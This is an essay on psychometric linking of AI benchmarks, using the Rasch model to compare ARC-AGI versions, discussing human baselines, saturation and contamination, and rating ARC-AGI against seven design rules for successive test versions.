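
A test-taker whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A system of ability 2 scores 88% on tasks of difficulty 0 and 27% on tasks of difficulty 3. The score drops only because the tasks are harder, since the system's ability is the same. Researchers already apply this statistical model to AI. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), for example, uses it to compare language models' abilities across benchmarks of different difficulty.

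In practice, nobody knows the difficulty of the new tasks at first. Suppose a system scored 88% on an old test whose tasks all have difficulty 0, and then scores 27% on the new tasks. The designers have also put some of the old tasks into the new test. Here are two possible results:

| Score on shared tasks | Score on new tasks | Ability now | Difficulty of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 27% | 2 | 3 |
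| 50% | 27% | 0 | 1 |

A score of 27% always means the system's ability is one unit below the difficulty of the tasks. In the upper row, the system does as well as ever on the shared tasks, so the new ones must be much harder. In the lower row, the system has become worse, perhaps because the company now gives it less computing power. Without the shared tasks, the two cases would look identical.

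Designers can also link two tests by giving both to the same test-takers. ARC-AGI's makers have done this for the grid puzzles, so we can estimate how much harder ARC-AGI-2 is than ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which puts its ability 2.6 units above the difficulty of the older tasks and 0.8 units above that of the newer ones. ARC-AGI-2 was therefore about 1.8 units harder for this model. I calculated the other figures the same way from scores on both versions.

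| Test-taker | Extra difficulty of ARC-AGI-2, in Rasch units |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 2.5 |
| Winner of the 2024 contest | 3.9 |
| o3 as released, medium effort | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 1.5 |
| Average person | 0.2 |

The figures are rough. They treat all the tasks in a version as equally hard, and different people took the two tests. The first three systems scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, and Chollet and colleagues regard scores that low as noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98% on ARC-AGI-1 is so near the maximum that one more or one fewer correct answer would change its figure considerably.

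Still, if the Rasch model fitted, the extra difficulty would be about the same for everyone, but it was much smaller for people than for any of these systems. If ARC-AGI-2 had been only 0.2 units harder for o3, o3 would have scored about 49% on it, not 3%.

This is what the makers wanted, but it means that one scale can't describe both people and AI. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that Rasch's approach to measurement depends on invariance, the requirement that comparisons hold whichever tasks and test-takers are involved. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't seem to meet this requirement when people are compared with AI systems, so equal scores are weak evidence of equal general ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an extension of Rasch's model for cases like this, with an extra term for how well a given system suits a given task.

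Comparing how much harder a new version is than the last one for AI and for people might measure the remaining gap between them better than a launch score does. The difference in added difficulty appears to have shrunk between 2025 and 2026, although training on similar puzzles could account for some of the change.

### If shared tasks leak

Shared tasks stay in use longer, so they have more time to leak, and a leak can distort the whole scale. Suppose a system of ability 2 has seen the shared tasks and gets 98% of them right. The Rasch model would estimate its ability at 3.9. Since the system gets 27% of the new tasks right, the model would estimate their difficulty at 4.9 instead of 3. Anyone who used that figure to estimate other systems' ability from their results on the new tasks would overrate them all by nearly two units.

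The safest remedy is to keep the shared tasks away from companies' servers. The makers could give them only to systems they can run themselves, such as contest entries and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They could also save copies of those models before writing the new tasks, so that the copies could not have trained on the new tasks. The makers have already come close to this by running the contest winners of 2020 and 2024 on ARC-AGI-2. They would then test commercial models only on the new tasks, having already measured how difficult those tasks are, at least for the kinds of system they had used.

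A link also needs test-takers who get some tasks wrong. *PISA-Bench* (2025) describes an attempt to place AI models on the scale of PISA, the international school test. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered every available reading question correctly, and the Rasch model gives a perfect score an infinite ability. The researchers had capped ability at 3, so GPT-4o received the corresponding 800 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 presents the same problem. To link that test with a later one, the makers would have to use results from weaker systems or from the standard harness.

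### Why the move to games breaks the link

The Rasch model can't link ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 in this way, because it deals with tasks that a system either solves or fails, while a score on ARC-AGI-3's games also depends on the number of moves. The Decoder noted when ARC-AGI-3 launched that the change of metric makes the scores incomparable.

The makers could avoid this problem by counting only whether a system finishes each level. But the grid puzzles and the games would still have no tasks in common, and the games require abilities that the puzzles don't. *Rating the Raters* explains that a Rasch scale has to begin with a definition of the one property it measures. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the grid versions as measuring "passive fluid intelligence" and the games as testing adaptation to new interactive environments. A system could improve greatly at one without improving at the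 other.

Giving both tests to the same systems doesn't solve the problem either, because the steep drop in their scores from the puzzles to the games reflects harder tasks, newly tested abilities, a different scoring rule and the limits of the standard harness all at once.

Intermediate tasks would help separate these causes. The makers could put a grid puzzle into the game interface, with all the demonstrations on screen, and let the system paint the answer cell by cell. Any drop from its score on the ordinary puzzle would come from the interface. They could also give systems written instructions for some of the games. Comparing scores with and without instructions would show how much of the difficulty comes from working out the rules and the goal.

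If the makers don't want to do this, they should treat a new format as a new benchmark. Calling the games "version 3" suggests a continuity that the scores don't have, and the same will be true of ARC-AGI-4 if it tests invention.

### Keeping old tests without letting them go stale

Companies have good reasons to stop reporting old benchmarks, but this makes comparisons harder. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models had their strongest results on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MATH-500, a set of maths problems. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on either, so nobody can use these tests to see how far behind the Indian models are. A missing score is also ambiguous, because the company may consider the test saturated, may have skipped it because of its cost, or may have left out a bad result.

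ARC Prize does better here because its leaderboard still has a page for each version. Old versions are also useful for testing small or cheap models, which may be years behind the best ones.

One objection to keeping a test fixed is that it goes stale. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 43% of benchmarks up to two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but this evidence is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. They found stronger evidence that tests with more tasks tended to be less saturated. They list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation, but their data predates the high scores of 2026.

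The nearest parallel to ARC-AGI's successive versions is GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks from 2018. Models passed its human baseline in about a year, and in 2019 many of the same researchers released SuperGLUE. They openly chose tasks that were hard for existing methods, and kept two GLUE tasks, one in a different format. Models passed the SuperGLUE human baseline by January 2021. Replacing GLUE caused much less argument than replacing versions of ARC-AGI, probably because nobody had presented GLUE as a measure of progress towards AGI.

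LiveBench, which started in 2024, regularly replaces some of its questions with new ones, many of them based on recent maths contests, papers and news. Models are therefore less likely to have seen the questions in training. But scores from different months come from different questions, so a higher score may just mean an easier set. LiveBench dates each release, so readers can at least tell when two scores come from different sets. ARC-AGI's makers could do something similar by writing a new batch of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles each year to the original specification. A drop in scores on the new batch would suggest that models had memorised old tasks. This test would not reveal training on lookalike puzzles, because that training would raise scores on the new batch too.

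Dynabench, from Facebook's AI researchers, goes further by having people write questions while a current model answers them. The questions that fool the model go into the next round of the test, and researchers can train better models on them. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation. It also has an extreme form of the selection problem, since each round consists of a particular model's failures. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that progress with such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. A test can therefore stay hard after it has stopped helping researchers build better models.

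Another approach is to combine many benchmarks, on the assumption that each will eventually become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI introduced in 2025, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It uses a formula close to Rasch's, with an added term for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to place them all on one scale. In late 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Few single benchmarks could have shown this, because most are either too hard at the start of such a period or too easy by the end.

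A combined index still depends on the assumption that one number can summarise what a model can do. Hardt warns that rankings based on many varied tasks are sensitive to irrelevant changes, and that adding weak models to some popular benchmarks can change the order of the top models. An index is therefore better for following general progress than for deciding whether a particular gap between AI and people has closed.

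### Keeping "human level" the same

IQ tests show how designers can revise a test without changing what its scores mean. An IQ of 100 is the average for people of the same age in a representative sample. During the twentieth century, average scores in many countries rose by about three points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Without revisions, the average would have risen well above 100. Publishers therefore test a new sample every decade or so and set its average to 100 again.

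Test publishers also give the old and new editions to the same group of people. When 240 people took the 1997 and 2008 editions of the Wechsler test for adults, they scored about three points lower on the newer one. The same performance therefore earns a lower score than it used to. This does not move the goalposts, because 100 still means average, as the publishers said it would, and the scores of people who took both editions can be used to convert between them.

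ARC-AGI's human figures have no such constant meaning. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98% listed for people on ARC-AGI-1 and the 100% listed on ARC-AGI-2 must be interpreted very differently. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline differs from both. ARC Prize wrote in April that it now reflects "more typical human play", but it still excludes everyone who failed.

The benchmark's makers could follow the IQ publishers by recruiting and paying people the same way for every version, counting everyone who makes a serious attempt, and having some of them take two versions. They should publish the full range of human scores, so that readers can compare an AI with the average person or with a higher standard, depending on what they think AGI requires.

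The comparison with IQ is limited because IQ norms compare people with each other and so move with the population. The standard for AGI should not rise if people get better at ARC-AGI games through practice, so the benchmark's makers should keep the results of their original human test group as a fixed reference.

### Publishing the selection and numbering the changes

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designers to aim for leading models to score between 0.1% and 10% at first. It cites Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, for the idea of making questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Harder questions make a benchmark last longer, but aiming for low scores also encourages designers to pick whatever current models fail. And a test on which everyone scores near zero can't distinguish between the models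 people use today. Including easier tasks shared between versions would fix that and also link the versions' scores.

If designers select for difficulty, they should publish how many candidate tasks they started with, how many they dropped for each reason, and how AI did on the dropped ones. ARC-AGI's makers publish more than most. *ARC-AGI-3* explains the selection rules but gives no breakdown of what happened to the 279 candidate games left out of the released sets. Some may have failed the human test, and others may have been early drafts.

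Version numbers matter because small changes can alter published results. In the launch post for ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the four models tested, at 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The paper, in a revision dated 20 April 2026, lists scores "at release" of 0.50% for Opus and 0.40% for Gemini. The makers had relaxed the scoring rule on 14 April, which may explain these increases. But it can't explain why GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else must have changed too. These scores are tiny, but a similar discrepancy between strong models would change which one was reported as the leader.

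The revised paper also gives two different limits on a level's score. Its text sets the limit at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio of human to AI moves at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%.

ARC Prize already records small changes to the games as new versions. Its changelog shows, for example, that the game tn36 went from version ab4f63cc to ef4dde99. ARC Prize should also number versions of the scoring rule and both harnesses, and print those numbers beside every score, as in "ARC-AGI-3, scoring 2, standard harness 1". Version numbers matter most for the provider adapter, because it relies on features that each company can change.

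### ARC-AGI's record on the seven rules

| Rule | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the trigger | Partly met | The makers promise a new version roughly every year, but name no score that would bring one forward. |
| State what a score will show | Partly met | They warned in March 2025 that passing the first two versions would not prove AGI, but the launch post for ARC-AGI-3 had no such warning. |
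| Keep reporting the old version | Met | The leaderboard covers all three versions, and the makers have published scores for GPT-6.2 on each. |
| Include shared tasks | Partly met | ARC-AGI-2 reused some older tasks, but the makers have not put the versions on a common scale, and the games share no tasks with the grids. |
| Fix the human baseline | Not met | The human figure means something different in each version, and the makers changed the ARC-AGI-3 baseline three weeks after launch. |
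| Publish the selection of tasks | Mostly met | The papers describe the criteria in detail, but don't count how many candidates failed each one. |
| Number changes to harness and scoring | Partly met | The makers label the two harnesses and number revisions of games, but the scoring change of April 2026 has no version number. |
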